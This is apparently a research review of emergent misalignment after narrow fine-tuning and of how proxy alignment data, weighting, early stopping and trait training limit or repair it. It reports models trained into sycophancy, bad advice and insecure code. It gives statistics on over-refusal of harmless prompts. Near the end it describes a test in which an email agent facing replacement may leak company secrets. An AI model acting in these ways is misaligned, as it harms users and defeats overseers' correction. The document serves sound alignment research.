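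The difficulty of learning narrow rules therefore cannot fully explain how a model fits the proxy data and stays misaligned elsewhere. The result should depend on which gate is easier to learn. An exception for the proxy data may also need little learning, because the original model already behaves well on those prompts and training only has to preserve that behavior.

A model can more easily treat a proxy dataset as an exception when the dataset covers few situations. Azarbal and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which Gemma named a colour based on a point's position and a trigger word. The trigger words came from several categories, including positive emotions. Once Gemma had learned the task, they fine-tuned it on positive-emotion words with two of the colours swapped. Accuracy on all other categories fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category restored the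 right answers for that word but barely helped categories absent from the data. With five words from a single category, accuracy also improved in other categories.

The number of distinct examples matters in a similar way for bad behaviour. Soligo and Turner could produce a narrowly misaligned model without any penalty by training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for rank 32. These models performed poorly. They gave much less bad medical advice and, in some cases, gave misaligned answers only in Mandarin. A proxy dataset is usually larger than this, but repeated training on a small one could teach good behaviour that doesn't spread.

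Breadth may also help explain why two studies of data mixing got different results. Soligo and Turner mixed bad medical advice with good advice in other domains, and the model still became emergently misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. To eliminate general misalignment, they had to dilute the bad advice 1:12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Kaczér and colleagues, however, removed most general misalignment by mixing in 5% ordinary answers, and the medical misbehaviour remained intact. Their result shows that narrow misbehaviour is not too hard to learn with the ordinary loss.

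The results may differ partly because the researchers had different standards. Kaczér and colleagues still found some misalignment, which would not satisfy researchers aiming for zero. But their proxy data also covered many kinds of request, while good advice on other subjects covers only one. A model could fit that advice by behaving well on those subjects and still misbehave in open-ended conversation. Testing both kinds of good data in the same setup would show whether the variety of requests matters.

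Whether alignment training carries over also depends on how similar the new prompts are to the training prompts. In the arithmetic experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, proxy examples about common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, but corrections on more distant subjects did not. They concluded, partly from informal observation, that the distance in meaning between the proxy data and a new situation helps predict whether the proxy data will work there.

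Good examples that closely resemble the bad ones can make it easy for a model to learn a narrow rule that separates them. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on recipes in which fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The good and bad examples were all recipes, so the obvious difference between them was fish.

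When the good and bad examples are less closely matched, the easiest difference to learn may have nothing to do with good behaviour. For instance, HHH examples are conversations and insecure-code examples are code, so a model could learn to behave well in conversation and badly when a prompt looks like a programming task. Length can also separate good examples from bad, as it did in the financial data that Rao and colleagues used.

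*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how such accidental patterns arise when developers combine datasets from many sources. In one case, examples of rejecting false facts led a model to reject true ones too. Either removing some of those examples or adding examples of accepting true facts reduced the problem. The capital-city corrections have the same weakness, because a model could fit them by disagreeing with every claim about a capital. A developer could add cases where the user is right, so that always disagreeing would no longer fit the data.

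Good examples therefore need to be varied, but the model must also be able to distinguish them from the task data by a feature the developer intends. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a model's activations, which narrow fine-tuning shifted in much the same directions for unrelated test prompts as for the training prompts. They suggest that the model doesn't learn where the new behaviour should stop without examples that are both diverse and separable.

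### Has the model simply forgotten its alignment?

A rival explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on something new makes it lose something it had learned earlier. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as an instance of this, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing alignment. On this view, the model behaves badly in new situations because it has lost the earlier training that kept bad behaviour in check, not because it extends bad behaviour from the task data.

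The developer should use proxy data to rehearse the original alignment training if the main problem is forgetting, or to provide examples that contradict the broad rule if the main problem is generalisation.

If forgetting were the main cause, training on harmless task data should do much of the same damage. Kaczér and colleagues trained their 7B model on both good and bad versions of their four datasets. Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08% of the time.

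| Task data | Misaligned after good version (%) | Misaligned after bad version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34 | 4.01 |
| Legal | 0.33 | 25.29 |
| Medical | 0.00 | 19.75 |
| Security | 0.12 | 26.25 |

Forgetting could account for about a third of the increase after insecure code, but for almost none of it after bad advice. Some evidence does point to forgetting, however. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

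The explanations also differ for a model that has no safety training to forget. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but had never trained to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as the normal version. This is strong evidence that a model can become misaligned without losing safety training, although this one could still have lost good behaviour it learned as part of being helpful.

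Forgetting might also return a model to how it behaved after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned models with those of their pretrained versions, question by question. On the two larger question sets, the average correlation was about 0.3, so the pretrained models' scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores.

Even when fine-tuning weakens alignment, the model may keep the relevant knowledge. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple linear test can still detect harmfulness from a model's internal activity after fine-tuning on harmless data has made its refusals less reliable. The fine-tuning weakened the connection between recognising harm and refusing, but the model can still recognise harm.

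The toy colour result also fits generalisation better, although Azarbal and colleagues call it catastrophic forgetting. A model that had forgotten the colours and was guessing would be right some of the time, so an accuracy of zero suggests that the model applied the swapped colours everywhere. Forgetting probably contributes to some failures, especially after harmless training, but generalisation explains more of the misalignment that follows training on deliberately bad data.

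### How well can researchers predict the spread?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* averaged the original model's activations over the bad training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and misbehaviour after fine-tuning was −0.73, meaning that prompts nearer the training data tended to produce worse answers. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models.

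The figure somewhat overstates how well the method would work for a single prompt, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the model gave the best correlation. Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to a question could change the average misbehaviour score by more than 50 points out of 100, and the correlation with distance was close to zero. A developer who tests one wording of each question could therefore miss a serious failure.

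In these results, a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour fades with distance from the training data and also depends on format. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, with the content unchanged, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predict misbehaviour in one subject from misbehaviour in another. They fine-tuned five open models under many training settings, in some runs on unsafe medical or sports advice and in others on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The rates in the training subject and a new subject approximately followed

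Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_train)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that misbehaves on 50% of training-subject questions would misbehave on about 31% of new-subject questions. If the first rate rose to 84%, the second would rise to about 62%.

For unsafe medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, one line explained 97% of the variation across models and settings. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, with a median of 67% for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay, a standard method of keeping parameters small, barely affected the slope. These settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the original behaviour.

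Once the model had learned the behaviour well, training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice when compared at the same level of learning. But sycophancy spread almost completely to new subjects whichever layers the researchers trained.

The line from Mukherjee and colleagues can help judge the effect of proxy data, although they did not add any themselves. If proxy data only moves a model down the line, the model misbehaves less elsewhere because it has learned less of the task. If the model falls below the line, the data has made the learning more selective. The mixing results of Kaczér and colleagues look like the second case, since general misalignment fell sharply while the narrow misbehaviour did not.

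## What does raising the weight of the alignment data buy, and what does it cost?

If a model learns too little from its proxy data, the developer can raise λ in the objective L = L_task + λ · L_proxy. Raising λ from 1 to 10 multiplies the proxy data's contribution to the gradient by ten, roughly as if every good example appeared ten times. When Azarbal and colleagues did this, general alignment improved but the model learned less of its task.

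### Two theorems about the trade-off

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this objective mathematically. It assumes that the fine-tuner cannot obtain the data originally used to align the model and uses a proxy dataset instead. The alignment gap is the model's average loss on the original alignment data minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on it. The capability gap is the same difference for the task data, and smaller is better for both.

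Theorem 1 bounds the alignment gap of any model that minimises L:

alignment gap = O(1/λ) + O(‖D̂ − D‖) + O(E‖μ − μ̂‖) + O(E[KL(μ‖μ̂)])

O(·) means "at most a constant times". D and D̂ are the distributions of prompts in the original and proxy data, and μ and μ̂ are the distributions of responses to a given prompt. The double bars denote the distance between two distributions, and E is an average over the original prompts. Doubling the weight λ halves the first term, the only one that contains it, but doesn't change the other three, which depend on how badly the proxy data represents the original. For example, if the proxy data covers only capital cities, extra weight will not make it cover medicine.

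Theorem 2 bounds the capability gap:

capability gap ≤ λ · Σ D̂(x) · KL(μ̂(x)‖μ_f(x))

Here μ_f is the distribution of responses in the task data, and the sum runs over prompts x that occur in both datasets. Suppose a tenth of the proxy prompts also occur in the task data, and the two sets of responses to those prompts differ by a KL divergence of 0.61. The bound is then 0.061 at λ = 1 and 0.61 at λ = 10. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero at any weight.

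Both proofs compare the trained model with a hypothetical rival. The trained model minimises L, so the rival's L cannot be lower. In the proof of Theorem 1, the rival reproduces the proxy responses perfectly, and rearranging the inequality gives

L_proxy(trained) − L_proxy(rival) ≤ [L_task(rival) − L_task(trained)] / λ

Chen and colleagues assume a bound on the log-probabilities, which keeps the bracket below a constant and produces the 1/λ term. The remaining terms come from replacing the proxy data with the original alignment data. As printed, the assumption bounds log-probabilities only from above, which is true of any model because no probability exceeds 1. The proof also needs a lower bound, which would keep the probability of each response from getting too close to zero.

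In the proof of Theorem 2, the rival gives the task responses on every task prompt and the proxy responses on all others. The same inequality, rearranged differently, gives

L_task(trained) − L_task(rival) ≤ λ · [L_proxy(rival) − L_proxy(trained)]

This rival has the lowest possible task loss. It does worse than a perfect proxy model only on prompts that occur in both datasets, so the sum is over those prompts.

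The proof therefore assumes that the model could switch perfectly between task prompts and everything else. Soligo and Turner found that training tends not to produce such narrow solutions, so a real fine-tuning run may not produce the model that the theorem describes. This could explain why a higher weight reduced task performance in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, where the HHH examples and medical questions probably shared few or no prompts. In the theorem, datasets also overlap only where their prompts are identical. Chen and colleagues extend the idea to datasets on similar subjects, which is plausible but goes beyond what they proved.

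Theorem 2 gives only an upper bound on the capability gap, so the gap itself may not grow with λ even though the bound does. A simpler argument shows the direction of the effect. Compare a model that minimises L at a low weight with one that minimises it at a higher weight. The second cannot have a higher proxy loss or a lower task loss than the first, because then one of them would not be the minimum at its own weight. No such argument applies to general alignment, because it appears in neither term of the objective.

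Chen and colleagues tested their analysis on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They first trained it on Orca, a collection of general instructions answered by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the original alignment data. For the proxy data, they then used either Orca itself or one of two versions of the Alpaca dataset, which have the same prompts but different responses. At every positive weight, the version with GPT-4 responses gave a smaller alignment gap than the version with responses from an older OpenAI model. Orca itself gave the smallest gap.

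They also varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9 with Orca as the proxy data. Higher weights reduced the alignment gap and increased the capability gap. The capability gap was smallest when the task was editing code, which has little in common with Orca's general instructions. These results agree with the theorems, but they measured only losses, on data that was mostly not about safety, and did not test whether any of the models behaved badly.

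### An illustration with two adjustable numbers

A small made-up example shows how the same proxy loss can go with very different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose training minimises

(θ − 1)² + λ(θ + φ)² + cφ²

The number θ measures the model's tendency to misbehave on all prompts, and φ is a correction that applies only to prompts like the proxy data. The first term is the task loss, which pulls θ towards 1. The second is the weighted proxy loss, which is zero when the correction cancels the tendency. The third is the difficulty of learning the correction, so a small c means the model can easily treat the proxy prompts as an exception. Only θ affects behavior on other prompts, so true misalignment is θ².

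Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives φ = −λθ/(λ + c). Putting this back into the objective leaves (θ − 1)² + κθ², with κ = λc/(λ + c), and the minimum is at

θ = 1/(1 + κ)

| c | λ | Proxy loss | Task loss | True misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 100 | below 0.000001 | 0.0082 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0069 | 0.69 | 0.028 |
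| 10 | 100 | 0.00008 | 0.81 | 0.0098 |

With c = 0.1 and λ = 1, the proxy loss is 0.0069 and misalignment is 0.84. With c = 10 and λ = 10, the proxy loss is again 0.0069, but misalignment is thirty times lower.

Giving the alignment data more weight barely reduces misalignment when the exception is easy to learn. κ is always smaller than c, so with c = 0.1 misalignment cannot fall below 1/(1.1)², or about 0.83, however large λ becomes. Extra weight does reduce misalignment when the exception is hard to learn, but raising λ from 1 to 10 also raises the task loss from 0.23 to 0.69.

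This example overstates the trade-off because the model cannot misbehave on task prompts alone. Suppose it also has a number ψ that acts only on those prompts, so that the task loss becomes (θ + ψ − 1)² and learning ψ adds a penalty of dψ². With c = 10, d = 0.1 and λ = 1, the task and proxy losses are both 0.0068 and true misalignment is 0.0083. The model learns the task and stays aligned elsewhere, as the models of Kaczér and colleagues largely did. How much task performance the model gives up to stay aligned therefore also depends on whether an exception for the task prompts is easier to learn than one for the alignment prompts.

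### Why a weight can lose its force

Weights also matter less once a model fits its examples closely. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of an unweighted example with respect to the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The gradient's size is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, where even a weight of 100 raises it only to 0.1.

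Researchers first studied this effect in networks that sort examples into classes. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weighting changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings made no discernible difference. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect.

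*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2021) gives an intuitive explanation for the simplest case, where a straight line can separate two classes of points. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss then approaches the line with the widest margin on either side. Giving a point a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and the extra copies do not move that line. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves related results for deep networks. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training. It proves that, for very wide networks trained with a squared loss, weighted and unweighted training end at nearly the same model. Regularisation changes this only if it is strong enough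 to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

Experiments with strong regularisation support this view. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided training data into groups and gave more weight to whichever group had the highest loss. One task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. With standard training, the network correctly classified 41.1% of test images in its worst group with or without this weighting, because it fitted almost every training image in both cases. With a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy in the worst group was 86.7% with the weighting and 37.8% without it. With early stopping, the figures were 88.3% and 25.0% respectively.

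Sagawa and colleagues also tried giving rare groups a fixed extra weight, which is closer to raising λ. The extra weight helped on both image tasks when they tuned the regularisation and stopping point. But on a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group was 64.8% with the extra weight and 66.4% without. Training seemed to favour the rare group at the expense of the others.

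Later work qualifies the claim that weights do not matter. Wang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy causes the problem because it falls off exponentially as the model becomes more confident. When they used a loss that falls off more slowly, the weights did influence the final model, and test accuracy improved by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies models too small to fit every example. These models have to make some errors, so the weights still affect which ones.

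Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* why weights help early in training. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to distinguish the two rare digits only around step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it distinguished all four by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network takes longer to learn distinctions that contribute less to the training data, and weighting evens out the learning speeds. The final result is the same with or without weighting.

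Language-model fine-tuning usually stops before the model fits every token. Most responses could also continue in several reasonable ways, so some loss remains unless the model memorises the examples. This remaining loss may be why Azarbal and colleagues could still change their model's behaviour by raising λ. The effect would probably be weaker after many passes over a few hundred examples. The classifier studies all concern groups that appear in the training data, whereas general alignment concerns situations that do not, so those situations cannot be given more weight directly.

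If well-fitted examples have little influence, a developer may gain more by choosing examples that the model still gets wrong. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated harmful prompts that a model already refused from those it answered. They paired every prompt with the same refusal and added one group or the other to the fine-tuning data. On three models, the prompts that the model had answered gave better protection. They then scored prompts more finely, by how far the model's own response was from a safe one. With Llama3-8B-Instruct and seven tasks, the model still complied with 59.23% of harmful requests on average after adding 1% of safety data chosen at random. Choosing the same amount by score reduced this to 13.70%, without any increase in weight.

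### Costs to general ability

The theorems concern how much worse the model does on the new task, but heavy training on safety data can also damage abilities that the model already had. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this by fine-tuning models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, paired with safe responses. It compared training on this safety data alone with training on the same data plus 12,000 general examples. Adding general examples reduces the safety data's share of the training much as a lower weight would, though the paper did not vary λ itself.

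In the table, jailbreak success is the percentage of a separate set of jailbreak prompts that produced harmful answers. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and MT-Bench scores open-ended answers out of 10.

| Model and training | Jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
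| Full, safety only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| Full, safety and general | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| LoRA, safety only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| Full, safety only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
| Full, safety and general | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 7.10 |
| LoRA, safety only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 7.31 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone almost eliminated successful jailbreaks but lowered every measure of ability. Adding general data restored some ability but reduced safety somewhat. Mou and colleagues varied the amount of general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples and found the same trade-off throughout.

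Refusals could account for much of Llama's fall to 9.34% on MMLU. Mou and colleagues read some of the models' answers and found that the models trained only on safety data often refused harmless instructions. Llama probably hadn't lost the knowledge that MMLU tests, because guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and its score for writing code fell only from 68.63 to 66.28.

LoRA avoided most of the loss of ability. On Llama, it reduced jailbreak success to 0.45% with little change in ability, even without general data. Mistral-7B lost more, with MMLU falling from 56.81 to 53.36 and MT-Bench from 6.55 to 6.20. The amount of ability lost therefore depends heavily on the training method. However, Mou and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still misbehave in other ways.

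### Over-refusal

Safety data often makes models refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reported that a small number of safety examples made open models much safer, but too many made them overly cautious. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning with added pairs of toxic prompts and refusals, but they also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. This over-refusal appeared early in training.

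Over-refusal can also make a weight λ look better than it is. A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so a developer who tests only on harmful prompts would see a perfect score. To choose λ safely, the developer also needs to test on harmless prompts, especially ones that resemble harmful requests.

The content of the safety data affects how much over-refusal it causes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements, rationales, and both. Training on rationales alone led to the fewest false refusals at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models tend to refuse harmless requests that resemble cues associated with refusal in the training data. Adding 248 harmless examples matched to those cues gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than adding about 22,000 general ones. In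 both cases, better data reduced over-refusal, which developers might otherwise try to control by lowering the weight of the safety data.

### Stopping early

A developer can also limit misalignment by training for less time. Betley and colleagues had concluded from one model that this was unlikely to work, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) were more optimistic in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two random seeds each. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences and counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

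For each of the seven runs that became misaligned, the researchers looked for the last saved version before the difference became significant. In five runs, that version had at least 90% of the final model's skill at writing insecure code. Those five kept about 98% on average and the other two kept 75% and 87%, for an overall average of 93%. The safe stopping point varied, even between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so a developer would have to test each run separately.

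Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance and lost 76.5% of its misalignment.

Early stopping did much worse on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and none could keep 90% of its task performance while staying aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because medical advice is closer in meaning to their test's questions about harm. Code is an easier case because a model can become good at writing insecure code before its behaviour changes elsewhere.

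The difference between datasets may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no comparable opportunity with risky financial advice, although they tried 29 learning-rate schedules. With only the 24 standard question prompts, some runs seemed up to 17 points better aligned than others with higher loss, but this difference mostly disappeared with 200 or more questions, so it was probably noise. On 320 questions about harmful topics, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, so the runs that had learned the training data best were usually the least aligned.

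The two studies also measured learning differently. A model's skill at writing insecure code can level off while its training loss keeps falling, and misalignment might develop in that period. If so, stopping early would lose little skill, even though no schedule produced better alignment at the same loss.

Early stopping may also leave some misalignment that ordinary tests miss. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

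## Does more alignment data help, or only more varied data?

Giving good examples a higher weight makes a model learn more from them, but it doesn't add new situations. To protect the model in more situations, a developer can collect more examples or more varied ones. It is hard to tell which matters, because larger datasets are usually more varied too. Kaczér and colleagues got steady improvements by adding more random examples. But Bakman and colleagues added four times as much general safety data as task data and still didn't fix their models' mistakes about privacy.

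### The coloured-points experiment

In the toy colour task from Azarbal and colleagues, Gemma has to name a colour from a point's position and a trigger, which is a word or a random string. There are 15 triggers in each of seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions, and random strings such as "kf4w6ec". Depending on the point's position, the right answer is orange or green for words, and green or blue for random strings.

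The researchers first taught Gemma the rule with 1,680 examples, using 12 triggers from each category and 20 points for each trigger. Gemma then named every colour correctly, even for new points and for triggers left out of training. In this experiment, knowing the original rule stands in for being aligned.

They then changed the rule only for positive emotions, so that the right answers became blue and orange. The task data had 180 examples, with 20 points for each of nine new positive-emotion words. Gemma learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

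The proxy data consisted of triggers from another category with their original colours. The first test used one extra trigger and 20 data points, about 11% of the size of the task data. Gemma then gave the right colours for that trigger and kept the new rule for positive emotions, but it still failed on other triggers from the same category. For example, a model trained on "pizza" could still get "burger" wrong. Random strings were the exception, since training on a single one restored much of the lost accuracy on triggers Gemma had not seen.

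The effect of adding five triggers from one category depended on the category. Objects, foods, actions and animals needed several triggers to improve, but the improvement then spread to other categories. Negative emotions improved slowly, and the improvement rarely spread.

Azarbal and colleagues explain these differences by semantic distance, or how far apart two things are in meaning. "Sad" is close to "happy", so a model that learns new colours for "happy" will tend to use them for "sad" too, and the proxy examples have to overcome that tendency. A random string has almost nothing in common with "happy", so the model can easily learn that the new rule doesn't apply to it.

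This explanation is plausible, but random strings are weak evidence for it. Gemma had already learned a different colour rule for them than for words, and one example may have been enough to bring that rule back. The contrast between negative emotions and the other words is better evidence because those categories all began with the same rule.

The experiment also doesn't separate the amount of data from its variety. Going from one trigger to five also raises the number of proxy examples from 20 to 100. Researchers could separate the two by comparing one trigger with 100 examples to five triggers with 20 examples each. With five triggers, the proxy data is also more than half the size of the task data, while Azarbal and colleagues kept it below a quarter in their main experiments.

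### Distance from the task data and distance from the test

The arithmetic experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion, because only corrections about common divisors protected questions about common divisors. In the coloured-points experiment, the most distant category recovered most easily.

The results on coloured points suggest that proxy data works better when it is easy to tell apart from the task data, while the arithmetic results suggest that it should be close to the situations where the model might misbehave. These aims can conflict, because misbehaviour often spreads first to situations that resemble the task data. This makes negative emotions hard to protect.

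The common-divisor corrections avoid the conflict. They cover the same subject as the task data, but the user's answer is wrong in the corrections and right in the task data. The model can check the answer, so it can learn to agree with correct claims and reject false ones, as the developer wants.

In the medical experiment, the diverse safety dataset worked better than the HHH examples, which is some evidence that variety helps. But the two datasets came from different sources and covered different subjects, and the HHH answers had problems, so variety may not be the main reason for the improvement.

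### Training on beneficial traits

Good behaviour spread much further in the reinforcement learning study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, which replaced 5% of the ordinary training data with conversations about beneficial traits. The conversations covered fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one domain, and each came with criteria for a good response. In one example, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 working robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, and a good response avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic improvement.

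The comparison model received only ordinary data. On new conversations of the same kind, training on the traits raised the score from 0.406 to 0.607. On the 53 benchmarks from other sources, scores improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The changes were statistically significant on 33 of these benchmarks, with scores rising on 30 and falling on three.

The researchers then trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, to test how far training in a single domain would spread. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. On a test with coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. However, on a test based on the questions from Betley and colleagues, the improvement was only 3.7 points and could have been due to chance.

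The prompts alone did not produce these gains. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding the traits improved seven of ten representative benchmarks, but none improved significantly when the same trait conversations were used to reward general helpfulness. This suggests that, for ordinary proxy data, varied questions will not help much unless the answers clearly show the intended behaviour.

Refusals explain only part of the improvement. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on prompts that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also lost no measured ability, and its score on a software engineering benchmark rose by 7.1 points.

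The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 53 benchmarks used real conversations from OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average improvement was only 3.6 points.

Several differences could explain why conversations about health had such broad effects when corrections about capital cities did not. The health conversations covered a narrow subject but probably rewarded varied behaviour, while the capital-city data taught a single behaviour. The ordinary reinforcement learning data was also not designed to teach misbehaviour, so the good examples had less to counteract. And 5% of a large training run may be far more than a few hundred examples. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

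Jagadeesh and colleagues did test whether the trait training would protect the model during later fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. This is more encouraging than Tagade and colleagues' finding that good training beforehand gave unreliable protection. But Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

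### How quickly can a misaligned model recover?

A few good examples can also be enough to repair a misaligned model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 further training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. When the same amount of training used correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned.

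The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that good examples from the original subject reverse the bad training, whereas good examples from another subject mainly stop its effects from spreading. A developer who wants to keep the task behaviour might therefore prefer examples from another subject.

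The paper's analysis of GPT-4o's internal activity may explain why so few examples were needed. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features, and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced misalignment. If one feature affects behaviour on many subjects, a few examples that weaken it could improve behaviour on all of them. The researchers caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

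Preventing misalignment seems to take more good data than repairing it. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Some misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, and when only 25% of the health advice was incorrect.

Recovery also varies between models. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that good data repaired the full GPT-4.1 better than it repaired the smaller versions. The smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, did not recover from training on insecure code. Its average harmfulness score was 0.21 before the repair and 0.23 afterwards.

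Rao and colleagues found a response-length problem that raises a more general objection. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the 40 safe examples that seemed to repair their model may have provided more training than 40 shorter ones would.

It is less clear how much of the recovery was due to length. The paper's abstract attributes most of it to length, but the detailed results mainly show that the recovery no longer lasted once the lengths matched. The model still recovered soon after training on safe advice began. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a quick repair is permanent than against the claim that it happens.

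The experiment also used one model and mostly one dataset, so it cannot show that length explains GPT-4o's recovery, which happened with both code and health advice. Repeating the GPT-4o experiment with answers of equal length would be a better test. Even extensive retraining may not fully repair a model, since *Conditional misalignment* reports that some misbehaviour remained under a coding prompt after training on 10,000 HHH examples.

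### Training on documents before the examples

A model may also generalize further from a few examples if it already knows the reasons behind them. In Li and colleagues' method, model spec midtraining, the model trains on documents about its specification between pretraining and fine-tuning. After the cheese experiment, they applied the method to a safety problem. They fine-tuned the model on short conversations in which it followed its specification, then tested it in very different situations. In these tests, the model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company secrets.

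In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) retested the published models and got similar results. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model misbehaved. The conversations in these experiments included the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines | Qwen3-32B, Li | Qwen3-32B, Baines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
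| Original model | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Conversations only | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
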